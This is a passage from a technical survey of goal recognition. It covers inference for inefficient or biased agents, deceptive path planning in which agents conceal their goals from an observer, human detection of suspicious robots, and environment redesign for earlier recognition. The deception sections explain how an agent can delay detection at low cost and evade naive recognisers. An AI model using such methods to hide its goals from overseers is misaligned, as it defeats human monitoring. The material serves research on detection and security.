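| Visit to v | 2010 formula, β = 1 | 2010 formula, β = 0.1 | Ratio | Self-adjusting formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.969 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.984 |
| Second | 0.984 | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.575 |
| Third | 0.984 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.430 |
| Tenth | 0.984 | 0.482 | 0.393 | 0.338 |

By the tenth visit, the probability given by the self-adjusting formula has almost returned to the prior of 0.333. The formula requires solving one more planning problem for each goal, to find c(G), but the recogniser can do this before the agent starts to act. It ranks the goals in the same order as the 2010 method, so if inefficient behaviour makes the wrong goal look best, that goal still comes first, usually with a lower probability. Masters and Sardina suggest that a sharp drop in confidence could also alert a human to possible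 deception.

The formula can lower confidence in the inferred goal but never restore it. As observations accumulate, c(G, O) can only stay the same or rise, so RM can never increase. If an agent wanders at first and then walks straight to its goal, β stays low. Masters and Sardina leave this problem to future work.

They also state that the goals' probabilities always move closer together when behaviour becomes strictly less rational, but their zigzag example contradicts this. Between two points on the route, the cost rises for all three goals and β falls from 0.172 to 0.153, yet the top goal's posterior rises from 0.39 to 0.60. The agent's latest steps favoured one goal strongly enough to outweigh the lower β. The rise seems reasonable, but it means the guarantee can be relied on only when the extra cost is the same for every goal.

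The extended 2021 version of the paper, *Expecting the unexpected*, applies the new formula to the shortcut that uses only the agent's starting point and current location. The shortcut subtracts the same amount from every cost difference. With exponential weights, that amount cancels out, so the shortcut produces the same probabilities as the slower calculation, not just the same ranking.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

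The self-adjusting formula lowers confidence when an agent behaves strangely, but a mistake can be good evidence of a goal. Suppose a maze has three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. An agent uses the only key it can still get to open the first of two doors in front of the blue gem, then gets stuck at the second. Most people would conclude that it wanted the blue gem. But no plan that includes these actions can reach that gem, so the 2010 method sets c(G, O) to infinity and gives the true goal a likelihood of zero.

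*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with such failures by modelling how the agent plans. The modelled agent searches through a limited number of states, follows the partial plan it has found, then searches again from its new position. The limit, called the search budget, varies at random, with medium values more likely than very large ones.

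The agent searches with a version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that rates each state s by

f(s) = cost of reaching s + estimated cost from s to the goal.

Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest f next, but the modelled agent chooses a state with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/T), where a higher T makes the search more random. When its search budget runs out, the agent heads for the state it selected last. In the maze, its estimate of the remaining cost ignores doors, so a short search can lead it to open the first door before discovering that it needs another key. The failed attempt is therefore fairly likely if the agent wants the blue gem.

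An exact posterior would require adding up the probabilities of every partial plan the agent might have had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter, a method that keeps a limited number of weighted guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. Each guess, or particle, consists of a goal and a partial plan. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

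1. Draw a set of particles from the prior over goals, each with an empty plan.
2. At each time step, check whether each particle's plan covers the current state. If it does, follow it. If it doesn't, draw a new search budget and extend the plan towards that particle's goal.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, given the state that the particle predicts.
4. Add up the weights of the particles for each goal and normalise the totals to get the posterior.
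5. If a few particles have nearly all the weight, resample so that copies of them replace the weak ones. The recogniser can also revise particles, either by trying a goal close to the agent's current state or by replanning from around the point where a plan and the record diverged.

Most particles already have a plan for the next step, so each observation requires little new planning. A few steps can also provide strong evidence of the agent's goal, because the model assumes the agent is following a plan rather than making a new random choice at every step.

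Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This older method calculates in advance how valuable every state is for each goal, then assumes the agent picks actions at random but favours those that lead to valuable states. Three of the four test domains had too many states for the calculation to work well, so the researchers also tested an "oracle" version, which was given the agent's routes beforehand and so couldn't work on a live agent. The table shows results halfway through the agent's run. Times are averages per step, including preparation.

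| Domain (number of goals) | SIPS: true goal ranked first | Older method | Oracle version | SIPS: time | Older method: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 56% | 42% | 44% | 2.6 s | 0.2 s |
| Maze with gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 60% | 0.9 s | 154 s |
| Block words (5) | 84% | 49% | 80% | 4.2 s | 64 s |
| Network intrusion (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 s | 1,069 s |

Some of the agent's runs were optimal and others were inefficient. The model that SIPS uses had also generated the inefficient runs, which gave SIPS an advantage. In a fairer test, five people controlled the agent. Three-quarters of the way through their runs, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with block words. With runs from its own model, the figures were 73% and 87%. When the agent estimated distance crudely in block words, SIPS ranked the true goal first only 43% of the time,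 although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how randomly such an agent behaves.

Eight people also inferred the goal in ten maze runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the oracle version of the older method. In one run, the agent picks up a key and then turns back to fetch another, which it needs for the blue gem. At this point, people and SIPS switch to the blue gem as the likely goal. The older method still gives the yellow gem a high probability, because its model of random error makes undoing a previous step fairly likely.

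*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, distinguishes mistaken plans from mistaken actions and mistaken goals. In its model, the agent may occasionally take an action it didn't intend, such as dropping a block, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. For example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" with blocks may stack "paer" and later correct it. The study's 27 human participants identified "pear" as the goal as soon as all four letters were in the stack, despite the wrong order.

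In a maze experiment with 18 people, Alanqary and colleagues included runs where the agent locks itself out. In one of these, the agent unlocks the first door on the way to a red gem but has no key for the second. As soon as it opened the first door, people became confident that it wanted the red gem, and the limited-planning model also gave that goal a high probability. The random-error model instead shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across all 16 maze runs, the limited-planning model's inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.87. But when the agent's only mistakes were a few false steps, models with only random error matched human judgements slightly better. The best model therefore depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes, which the observer may not know in advance.

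### Errors with a pattern

Short-sighted planning is one of many biases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied eight departures from rationality in simulated agents. They inferred reward functions, which specify how much an agent values each outcome, instead of choosing among goals. A rational agent values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time. A short-sighted agent discounts the future too heavily, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and an agent with an illusion of control expects less randomness than there is. The eight also included ordinary random error, with its own β.

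Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased agent's errors as random noise could give worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. Random errors tend to average out over a long record, but a bias can push the inference in the same direction every time. More observations may then only make the recogniser more confident of the wrong answer. Knowing the type of bias also helped in their experiments, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

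A bias can even make an agent easier to understand if the recogniser models it correctly. The researchers tested this in 20 small random environments, where they calculated exact posteriors over 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, some strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. In their driving simulation, for example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not the driver cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake on the right instead, which reveals that preference. However, the recogniser had to know exactly which bias the agent had.

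When nobody can write down the bias, a recogniser may be able to learn it from examples. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a woman whose workplace is south-east of her home and whose grocery shop is north-east. She can reach the shop equally quickly by going north first or east first, but she always goes north first because she likes the park there. One day she walks east. A recogniser based only on efficiency can't determine her destination, but one that has learned her habit can infer that she is going to work.

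GRAIL collects recordings of agents pursuing each candidate goal and trains one policy per goal to imitate them. Its policies learn the demonstrators' detours and habits, whereas DRACO trains its policies to reach the goals efficiently. To score a goal, GRAIL averages the squared difference between the observed actions and those that goal's policy would choose. It then selects the goal with the smallest average, without any planning. Elhadad and colleagues tried three training methods. The simplest, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the recorded action in each state. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, also train the policy in a simulator, alongside a second network that learns to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

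The improvement was largest for systematic bias. In a grid world based on the park example, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 after seeing 20% to 40% of the agent's route. GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how useful each action is for each goal, scored 0.3 to 0.5. As in Chan and colleagues' driving example, knowing the bias made the behaviour more informative. The test was easy in one respect, though, because the agents had exactly the same habit as in the training recordings.

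In a second grid-world test, the agents made pointless turns on the spot before each action. The table compares F1 scores for this behaviour with scores for optimal behaviour.

| Goals | Actions observed | Pointless turns: GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | Optimal: GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
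| 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

When the agent made pointless turns, GRAIL's advantage grew with the number of goals. When the agent acted optimally, GRAQL beat behavioural cloning every time and lost to GAIL only when there were six goals. Each score is an average over ten tasks, and individual results varied widely, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The turns also followed a fixed pattern, which a policy can learn to imitate, so this test doesn't show how well GRAIL works when an agent errs at random.

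In a test with a simulated robot arm, Elhadad and colleagues added random noise to the arm's actions and showed the recognisers only 2% of each movement. GRAIL's F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's, and behavioural cloning did best overall.

GRAIL needs labelled recordings, seven per goal in the grid world and 150 for the robot arm. Someone must therefore already know what similar agents were trying to do, which isn't possible for an agent with an unfamiliar goal. Elhadad and colleagues therefore limit their claims to controlled settings with a closed list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) relaxes this restriction for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. It represents possible goals as short Python programs, so it can propose goals that nobody listed, but it still has to assume a model of how the demonstrator plans.

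### How people recognise inefficient movement

People don't seem to rely on efficiency as much as these recognisers do. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) analyses an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and guessed which one as quickly as they could. The arm followed 14 paths, seven to each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

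For each object, people were quickest when the arm took the path that stayed farthest from the other object. This path was straight for one object and the most curved option for the other. People were slowest when the start of a path overlapped a path to the other object, even though they saw only one path at a time.

The researchers ran the 2010 formula, the ratio and the current-state formula on a simulation of the same movements. All three converged on the correct object at the same point in each path. That point explained only 39% of the variation in how quickly people responded, and just 9% for one of the objects.

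The researchers suspect that people built up a small plan library during the experiment. Everybody saw all 14 paths in random order, so they soon learned to expect curves. To test this, the researchers designed an algorithm that finds the known path closest to the observed movement, then assumes that the agent will join that path and continue to the goal as efficiently as possible from there. If its library is empty, the algorithm works like the ratio. It explained 69% of the variation, or 80% when its library left out the observed path.

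The evidence comes from one simple task with 14 paths, and the researchers designed the algorithm after seeing the results. People may also have responded quickly just because the arm was moving away from the other object. Either way, the experiment shows that inefficient movement can be easier to recognise than efficient movement. It also suggests that Kautz's idea of matching behaviour against known plans is still useful, at least for agents whose habits the observer has been able to learn.

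### A bias or a different goal

Researchers can also try to infer the bias itself. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates which parts of a scene an agent tends to notice or overlook. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (2024) learns unknown action costs from example plans, which can have different goals. If the woman's earlier walks show that she avoids the main road, a recogniser could use her actual costs instead of map distances.

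The difficulty comes when both the bias and the goal are unknown. Suppose the woman walks through the park to the shop every day, although the main road is shorter. She may only want groceries but dislike traffic, or she may have two goals, to visit the park and to buy groceries. If her walk has a probability of 0.9 under each explanation, Bayes' rule multiplies both priors by the same number, so their relative probability doesn't change. The same happens every day, so after a hundred identical walks the observer can predict her route very well but knows no more about which explanation is right. A later section covers the formal version of this problem.

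A change in her surroundings might help show why she walks through the park. If the council closed the main road to traffic, a woman who only disliked cars would probably take the shorter route, while one who wanted to visit the park would keep going there. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses the same principle to study how far ahead agents plan, by choosing environments in which agents with different limits should behave differently. But an observer who has only a record of past walks can't close the road. Even if the road closes and she still goes through the park, she may just have got used to it.

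## Agents that conceal their goal

In adversarial recognition, the agent wants to mislead the observer about its goal. It may choose a less efficient plan to hide that goal, which undermines the assumption that agents prefer efficient plans.

### Deceptive steps

In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina define concealment by its effect on a recogniser. Their example is a convoy that takes an important passenger to one of five possible destinations while an observer tries to work out which. A step is deceptive if, after it, the recogniser assigns some other goal at least as high a probability as the true one. Otherwise the step is truthful.

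Under this definition, a step can be deceptive even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. An agent that takes the shortest route will make deceptive steps whenever that route suits another goal equally well. If all goals have equal priors, every run starts out deceptive, because the true goal is not yet more probable than the others.

An agent can hide its true goal or suggest a false one. Suppose there are three candidate goals. If the recogniser gives the true goal a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.4 and 0.2, the agent has hidden its goal, but the observer knows that the goal is uncertain. If the true goal has 0.2 and one of the others has 0.7, the agent has suggested a false goal, and the observer may confidently go to the wrong place. Masters and Sardina measure hiding by entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally probable. They measure the suggestion of a false goal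 by the gap between its probability and that of the true goal, which is 0.5 in the second example.

Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* that ambiguity is not deceptive, because an observer who correctly believes the true goal is one of several has not been deceived. They define an action as truthful if it is the first action of some optimal plan from the agent's current state to its true goal. An advantage of this definition is that it does not depend on any particular recogniser, but it also means that an agent on an optimal plan never acts deceptively, however wrong the recogniser is. The definition suits an observer who can guard every goal on a shortlist. The 2017 definition is more useful for an observer who can guard only one place, because a tie between goals is then nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

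### How late a warning can come

An agent cannot conceal its goal forever from an observer who sees everything, because it eventually stops at the goal. The last deceptive point is the last place on the route where some other goal is at least as probable as the true one. After that point, the true goal is the most probable until the agent arrives.

Masters and Sardina measure how late this point comes by the agent's progress rather than the number of steps it has taken. Progress is the cost from the start to the true goal minus the remaining cost. An agent could add steps by circling a false goal, which would deceive the observer for longer without bringing the agent any nearer to its true goal.

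The layout of the map limits how near it can get. The limit is the distance within which a goal must rank first, as in the airport example. For a goal g, this radius of maximum probability is

radius(g) = minimum over rival goals g′ of [cost(g, g′) + cost(start, g) − cost(start, g′)] / 2.

Suppose goals X and Y are each 10 steps from the start and 6 steps from each other. The radius of X is then (6 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 3. The table shows why, using each goal's current-state score (the remaining distance to the goal minus the goal's distance from the start) at positions on the shortest route between X and Y. The goal with the lower score ranks higher.

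| Steps to X | Steps to Y | Score for X | Score for Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 2 − 10 = −8 | Y |
| 3 | 3 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 3 − 10 = −7 | Tie |
| 2 | 4 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 4 − 10 = −6 | X |

No other position is better for an agent concealing its goal. The goals are 6 steps apart, so any position less than 3 steps from X is more than 3 steps from Y.

An agent heading for X can therefore cover 7 of the 10 steps to X before X has to rank first, and X may not rank first alone until only two steps remain. If guards need as long to reach X as the agent takes to walk five steps, they may arrive too late if they wait for the recogniser to single out X. Better sensors wouldn't help, since the recogniser in this example already has the agent's exact position. The guards would have to protect both goals or act while X is still only one of the possible goals.

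The radius depends on where the rival goals are. If Y were 14 steps from the start, the radius of X would fall to 1. If Y were 16 steps away, X would lie on a shortest route to Y and its radius would be zero, so the recogniser might not rank X first until the agent stopped there. If Y were only 4 steps from the start, on the way to X, the radius would be 6, and X would rank first as soon as the agent had passed Y. Moving the goals or the walls can therefore give an earlier warning, as the next section discusses.

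Unequal priors also change the distance. In the original example, suppose the guards consider X ten times as probable as Y before the agent moves. If the recogniser weights goals by exp(−β·Δ) with β = 1, X ranks first within 3 + ln(10)/2 ≈ 4.2 steps of X. This gives the guards a little more time, but X will also rank first for some agents heading for Y.

The formula assumes that travel costs the same in both directions, which is often untrue outside navigation. It also ranks X first when an agent is near X, whether the agent means to stop there or is only passing, so a high ranking does not prove that X is the goal.

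### What concealment costs

Masters and Sardina tested concealment on 50 problems from video game maps, adding three goals to each. They compared optimal routes with several kinds of concealing route and used the 2010 recognition method to check whether each route was deceptive at various points before the radius.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive 10% of the way to the radius | 50% | 90% | 99% |
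|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Partly concealed | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| Fully concealed | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully concealed, by way of a false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A route that fully concealed the goal was as little as 15% longer than the optimal route. Going to a false goal first made the route 74% longer and kept up the deception no further. An agent can therefore conceal its goal without appearing to wander. The shorter of the two fully concealed routes took thousands of times longer to compute than an optimal route, but Masters and Sardina point out that an agent could do most of that work in advance on a map it uses repeatedly.

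The optimal routes are just as important for a recogniser. Halfway to the radius, 40% of them were deceptive, although the agent was only trying to save effort.

Price and colleagues measured the same trade-off in three domains, with ten problems per domain and three candidate goals per problem. Their two recognisers update their answers after every action. Mirroring compares plan costs, and the second recogniser combines Mirroring with landmarks. The table shows the share of the plan during which each recogniser failed to rank the true goal first.

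| Domain | Optimal plan: cost | Mirroring | With landmarks | Plan that targets a false goal first: cost | Mirroring | With landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with keys | 6.8 | 72% | 31% | 14.0 | 92% | 83% |
| Block words | 8.0 | 54% | 33% | 17.7 | 87% | 79% |
| Package delivery | 13.7 | 44% | 40% | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |

Concealment lengthened plans more here than on the game maps. It made them more than twice as long in the first two domains and 55% longer in package delivery. This is probably due in part to how short the original plans were, since a detour of seven actions doubles a plan of seven. Price and colleagues also didn't design their methods to find the shortest concealing plan, so shorter ones may exist.

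Across the 13 methods compared, plans that cost more were generally more deceptive, but there were large exceptions. In the grid domain, one method added only 21% to the cost and kept the true goal from ranking first for 85% of the plan when the observer used Mirroring and 75% when it used landmarks. In block words, another method more than doubled the cost but reached only 67% and 37%, not much more than an optimal plan achieves. An observer therefore can't use a plan's extra cost to judge how well the agent is concealing its goal.

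Both sets of tests assume a naive recogniser, which expects the agent to act as if nobody were watching. Masters and Sardina consider this assumption reasonable for a first encounter. But Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* that, over repeated encounters, fixed concealment strategies steadily lost their effect on a recogniser that learned the true goal after each run.

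### How people respond

People who know that an agent may be hiding something could do better than a naive recogniser. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*. They showed 30 participants 15 videos each, told them that the agents knew they might be watched, and collected 430 valid judgements. In one set of videos, a hospital robot might be heading to a charging point or going to sabotage a scanner. In another, a warehouse robot might be storing boxes or stealing them. In the third, trucks and planes delivered three types of chemical that would be dangerous if they all reached the same place.

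Participants could press a button marked "Suspicious", which then let them press "Stop", or they could end the video by pressing "Safe". Two kinds of agent took an optimal route, one to a safe goal and one to a dangerous goal. The other three kinds all had a dangerous goal:

- The ambiguous agent kept a safe goal about as probable as the dangerous one.
- The loitering agent went straight towards the dangerous goal until it was about one radius away, then moved at random for a while.
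- The deceptive agent interrupted its approach with detours to places unrelated to its goal.

| Behaviour | Pressed "Suspicious" | Pressed "Stop" | Steps before "Suspicious" | Distance from a dangerous goal at that point | Actions between "Suspicious" and "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Optimal, dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
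| Ambiguous | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Deceptive | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

Concealment did more to delay suspicion than to prevent it. Participants flagged the deceptive agent nearly as often as the one that went straight to a dangerous goal, but took almost twice as many steps to do it. The ambiguous and deceptive agents also got about three steps closer to the goal before participants flagged them. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 steps, but the difference was statistically significant for the two behaviours combined.

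Participants stayed undecided longest when the agent loitered. They usually noticed the loitering while the agent was still fairly far from the goal, then waited about eight actions before stopping the agent, compared with two or three for an agent on an optimal route. Masters and colleagues conclude that loitering is the most suspicious of these behaviours. The results support this if suspicion means lasting uncertainty about motives, but participants flagged the direct approach to a dangerous goal slightly more often.

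The study doesn't show that people can detect concealment itself, because no agent was ambiguous, loitering or deceptive on its way to a safe goal. Participants may have reacted mainly to the danger. They also flagged 23% of the harmless agents, which took optimal routes. These false alarms were much more common in the delivery videos, where harmless agents also had to handle several chemicals.

### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

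The radius applies to a recogniser that notices and remembers every action and weighs them all consistently. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) models a more human observer, who can still hold a false belief even after the agent has reached its true goal.

Their first change is to use the observer's latest beliefs as the priors for the next step. After step t, the probability of goal G is proportional to

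Pₜ₋₁(G) · exp(−β·Δ),

where Δ is the simpler cost difference, c(G, O) − c(G). The value of β now depends on whether the latest step fits what the observer expected. If the step is on an optimal route to the goal that was leading, β is 1. If the step takes the agent directly away from that goal, it adds 2 to the cost of getting there and β falls to exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. The observer therefore gives full weight to evidence that confirms the current belief and little weight to evidence that contradicts it, which is a simple model of confirmation bias.

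In one example, an agent zigzags between goals 3 and 1 before going to goal 2. An ordinary recogniser with β = 0.1 is unstable, and its most probable goal changes several times. When the agent arrives, it gives goal 2 a probability of 0.49 and goal 3 a probability of 0.29. The extended model gives goal 3 a probability of 0.96 by the fifth observation and still does when the agent reaches goal 2, which has a probability of only 0.04. Updating the priors in this way also changes the outcome of Ramírez and Geffner's Noisy Walk, so that goal D remains more probable than goal E even after the agent has arrived at E.

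Multiplying the cost difference at each step by the previous posterior misapplies Bayes' rule. The cost difference already covers all the observations so far, so the early ones are counted again every time. The model is a worse recogniser than the one it modifies, but it has some support as a model of people. In an earlier experiment that Masters and colleagues cite, participants ruled out goals too soon and kept believing in a goal after the evidence had turned against it. The 2021 paper relies on worked examples, so it shows how such beliefs could persist but not how often they do.

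The model also limits the observer's attention, so when several events happen at once, the observer records only the one with the highest product of noticeability and relevance. An event is relevant if it would fit an efficient plan for one of the candidate goals. The observer is therefore most likely to miss events that fit no such plan, including evidence for a goal that isn't among the candidates.

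Finally, the observer's memories fade until it loses them, usually the oldest first. Forgetting where the agent started can change the ranking. Suppose goals A and B are both 10 steps from the start. The agent first moves to a point 6 steps from A and 8 from B, then takes one step that leaves it 7 from each. With the true starting point, the current-state formula gives 7 − 10 = −3 for both goals, so they tie. If the observer remembers only the last step, the formula gives 7 − 6 = 1 for A and 7 − 8 = −1 for B, so B ranks first.

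Observers can make these errors even when they expect deception. In a companion article, also called *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Smith and Kirley point out that magicians reliably fool audiences who know they are about to be fooled. In one card trick, a spectator memorises one of five cards, then the magician removes a card and shows the remaining four. The memorised card is missing, which impresses the spectator because they paid no attention to the other cards and can't tell whether those have changed. The same limits of attention and memory apply to a person reviewing a log of an agent's actions, though not necessarily to a program with the complete log.

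### When concealment looks irrational

A recogniser might be useful without identifying the goal. If concealment takes extra effort, the recogniser could look for wasted effort and raise an alarm. Masters and Sardina's rationality measure is a natural test, because it stays at 1 as long as the observed actions fit an optimal plan for at least one candidate goal and falls as the agent wastes effort.

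Whether this works depends on the route. In the example with goals X and Y, suppose an agent is going to X through a point P that is 3 steps from each goal.

| Route to X | Total cost | Rationality measure |
|---|---|---|
| Through P, where P is 7 steps from the start | 10 | 1 throughout |
| Through P, where P is 9 steps from the start | 12 | 0.83 at P |
| To Y first, then back through P | 16 | 1 as far as Y, 0.83 one step later, 0.63 at P |

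When P is 7 steps from the start, it lies on a shortest route to both goals. The agent conceals its goal as far as the radius allows without taking an extra step, so a recogniser has no detour to flag. Even a more suspicious recogniser can't infer an agent's goal from those seven steps if agents heading for X and agents heading for Y all take them. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, by Ang, Chan and colleagues, treats recognition as a game in which the agent also acts strategically. This approach can help an observer decide what to protect, but the observer still can't infer the goal from behaviour that is identical for both.

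When P is 9 steps from the start, concealing the goal adds two steps. The measure falls to 0.83, but an agent that took one wrong turn and walked back would get the same score.

The agent that visits Y first looks perfectly rational until it leaves Y. The alarm can help at that point, because the measure begins to fall when the agent is 5 steps from X, whereas the ranking doesn't favour X until 2 steps remain. Masters and Sardina note that a person would realise at once that Y wasn't the goal, because the agent didn't stop there. The 2010 method keeps ranking Y first until the agent reaches the radius, since it allows for the agent turning back. A recogniser could avoid this mistake by assuming that agents stop at their goal.

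After an alarm, the observer still has to work out which goal to protect. More generally, according to the 2026 suspicion study, a recogniser can flag irrational behaviour but can't explain it. Other kinds of evidence may help. For example, *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze* presents models that use people's gaze patterns to detect deception and adjust the inferred goal.

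False alarms can outnumber correct ones when concealment is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 agents is concealing a dangerous goal, and observers flag 88% of these agents and 23% of harmless ones, the rates for deceptive and safe agents in the suspicion study. Out of 10,000 agents, they would flag 88 dangerous agents and 2,277 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 27 would be correct. The harmless agents in that study all took optimal routes, and ones that wandered or made mistakes would probably cause even more false alarms.

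## Making goals easier to recognise

When agents with different goals behave in the same way, no recogniser can tell them apart, but changing the situation might make them distinguishable. For example, airport staff can move a barrier, a robot can take a route that makes its destination obvious, and a guard can walk to a spot with a better view. These changes do not alter the inference method, and they differ in how much they depend on the observed agent's cooperation.

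### Changing the environment

Goal recognition design is the task of analysing an environment in advance and changing it so that agents reveal their goals sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced the problem along with a measure called worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), which is the longest an agent can act before its goal must show. A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it is the start of an optimal plan for one candidate goal and also the start of an optimal plan for another. Then

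WCD = the number of actions in the longest non-distinctive sequence.

A high worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) means, despite the name, that goals are hard to distinguish. If the WCD is 0, the first action reveals the goal. The definition assumes that agents act optimally, actions are deterministic and the observer sees everything. Under these assumptions, once the observer has seen more than WCD actions, at most one goal can pass Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test.

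The main example is an airport hall, modelled as a grid five squares wide and five deep. Passengers enter in the middle of the bottom row and go to either the domestic gate in the top left corner or the international gate in the top right. They move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. Every shortest route to a gate has six steps, four up and two sideways, in any order, which gives 15 routes to each gate. On these routes, a sideways step shows which gate the passenger is heading for, but a step up fits both. A passenger can take all four upward steps before turning, so the WCD is 4.

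Now suppose the airport puts a barrier directly in front of the entrance. This removes a single action, the step from the entrance to the square above it. Ten of the 15 shortest routes to each gate begin with that step, so they are no longer possible. The other five begin with a step sideways, which reveals the gate at once, and the WCD falls to 0. Both gates are still six steps away, so the barrier costs passengers nothing. (Restricting an AI agent's tools would be a similar change.)

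Keren and colleagues calculate the WCD without listing every optimal plan by using a planner to plan for two imaginary agents at once, one for each goal. Each step the agents take together reduces their combined cost by a small discount, ε. In the airport, the two journeys cost 12 in total before the discount. If the agents separate after two steps, the cost is 12 − 2ε, and if they separate after four, it is 12 − 4ε. The lowest-cost joint plan therefore keeps them together as long as possible, and the number of shared steps is the WCD. The discount has to be small enough that neither agent takes a detour to stay with the other, and here any ε below 1/6 is small enough. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair, and the largest result is the WCD.

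A search then looks for the smallest set of actions to remove. It considers only actions in the pair of plans that currently determines the WCD, because removing any others would leave that pair intact. It also rejects any change that makes a goal harder to reach. On problems derived from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 benchmarks, with a limit of 30 minutes each, the search lowered the WCD in 47% of problems in the grid with keys, 21% in navigation, 14% in package delivery and 9% in block words. When it succeeded, it lowered the WCD by an average of about 3.4 actions in the first three domains and 1 in block words. More than a third of the block words searches ran out of time.

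In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) consider adding preconditions as well as removing actions. If passengers for the domestic gate had to collect a key from the bottom left corner, the WCD would again be 0, because only passengers for the international gate could start by going up. The corner is already on a shortest route to the domestic gate, so nobody would have to walk farther.

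### Detours and blind spots

The barrier guarantees early recognition only if passengers take shortest routes. A passenger heading for the international gate could step left first and then turn back, which adds two steps. A recogniser that relied on the design would immediately and wrongly infer that the domestic gate was the goal.

Keren and colleagues' 2019 article deals with this by giving every agent a budget for extra cost. A sequence is non-distinctive if it fits plans for two different goals and both plans are within the budget. With a budget of two extra steps, the WCD of the original hall rises from 4 to 6, and the single barrier makes no difference. A passenger can go left, up and right to get behind the barrier, then take three more steps up to the middle of the top row. Either gate is then two steps away, for a total of eight steps. Keren and colleagues reduce the WCD to 0 with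 three barriers, which must prevent anyone who starts towards one gate from reaching the other within the budget.

This form of the guarantee doesn't require the agent to cooperate. It applies equally to an agent that has lost its way and one that is hiding its goal, as long as the agent stays within the budget and its goal is on the list. The budget is difficult to choose, and would have to cover at least the 15% or so that full concealment added to routes on Masters and Sardina's game maps.

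Redesign can also give an earlier warning of an agent that conceals its goal without taking a detour. In the earlier example, the shortest routes to goals X and Y share seven steps, so the WCD is 7, which matches the limit set by the radius of maximum probability. If guards blocked the shared route, the agent would have to either separate sooner from agents heading for Y or take a longer route.

Imperfect sensors weaken the guarantee in another way, because the observer may miss an action that would reveal the agent's goal. If no sensor covers the square to the right of the airport entrance, a passenger can take one step there unseen, so the WCD is 1 even with the barrier in place. Adding a sensor to that square reduces the WCD to 0.

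Noisy sensors are harder to allow for. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, count a path as non-distinctive if any reading it might produce also fits another goal, however unlikely that reading is. This keeps the guarantee valid but makes it very cautious, since a sensor that is wrong once in a million readings counts the same as one that is wrong half the time. The article also treats the WCD as the longest an agent can keep its goal private. The calculation returns a path that achieves this, so it is as useful to an agent hiding its goal as to the designer.

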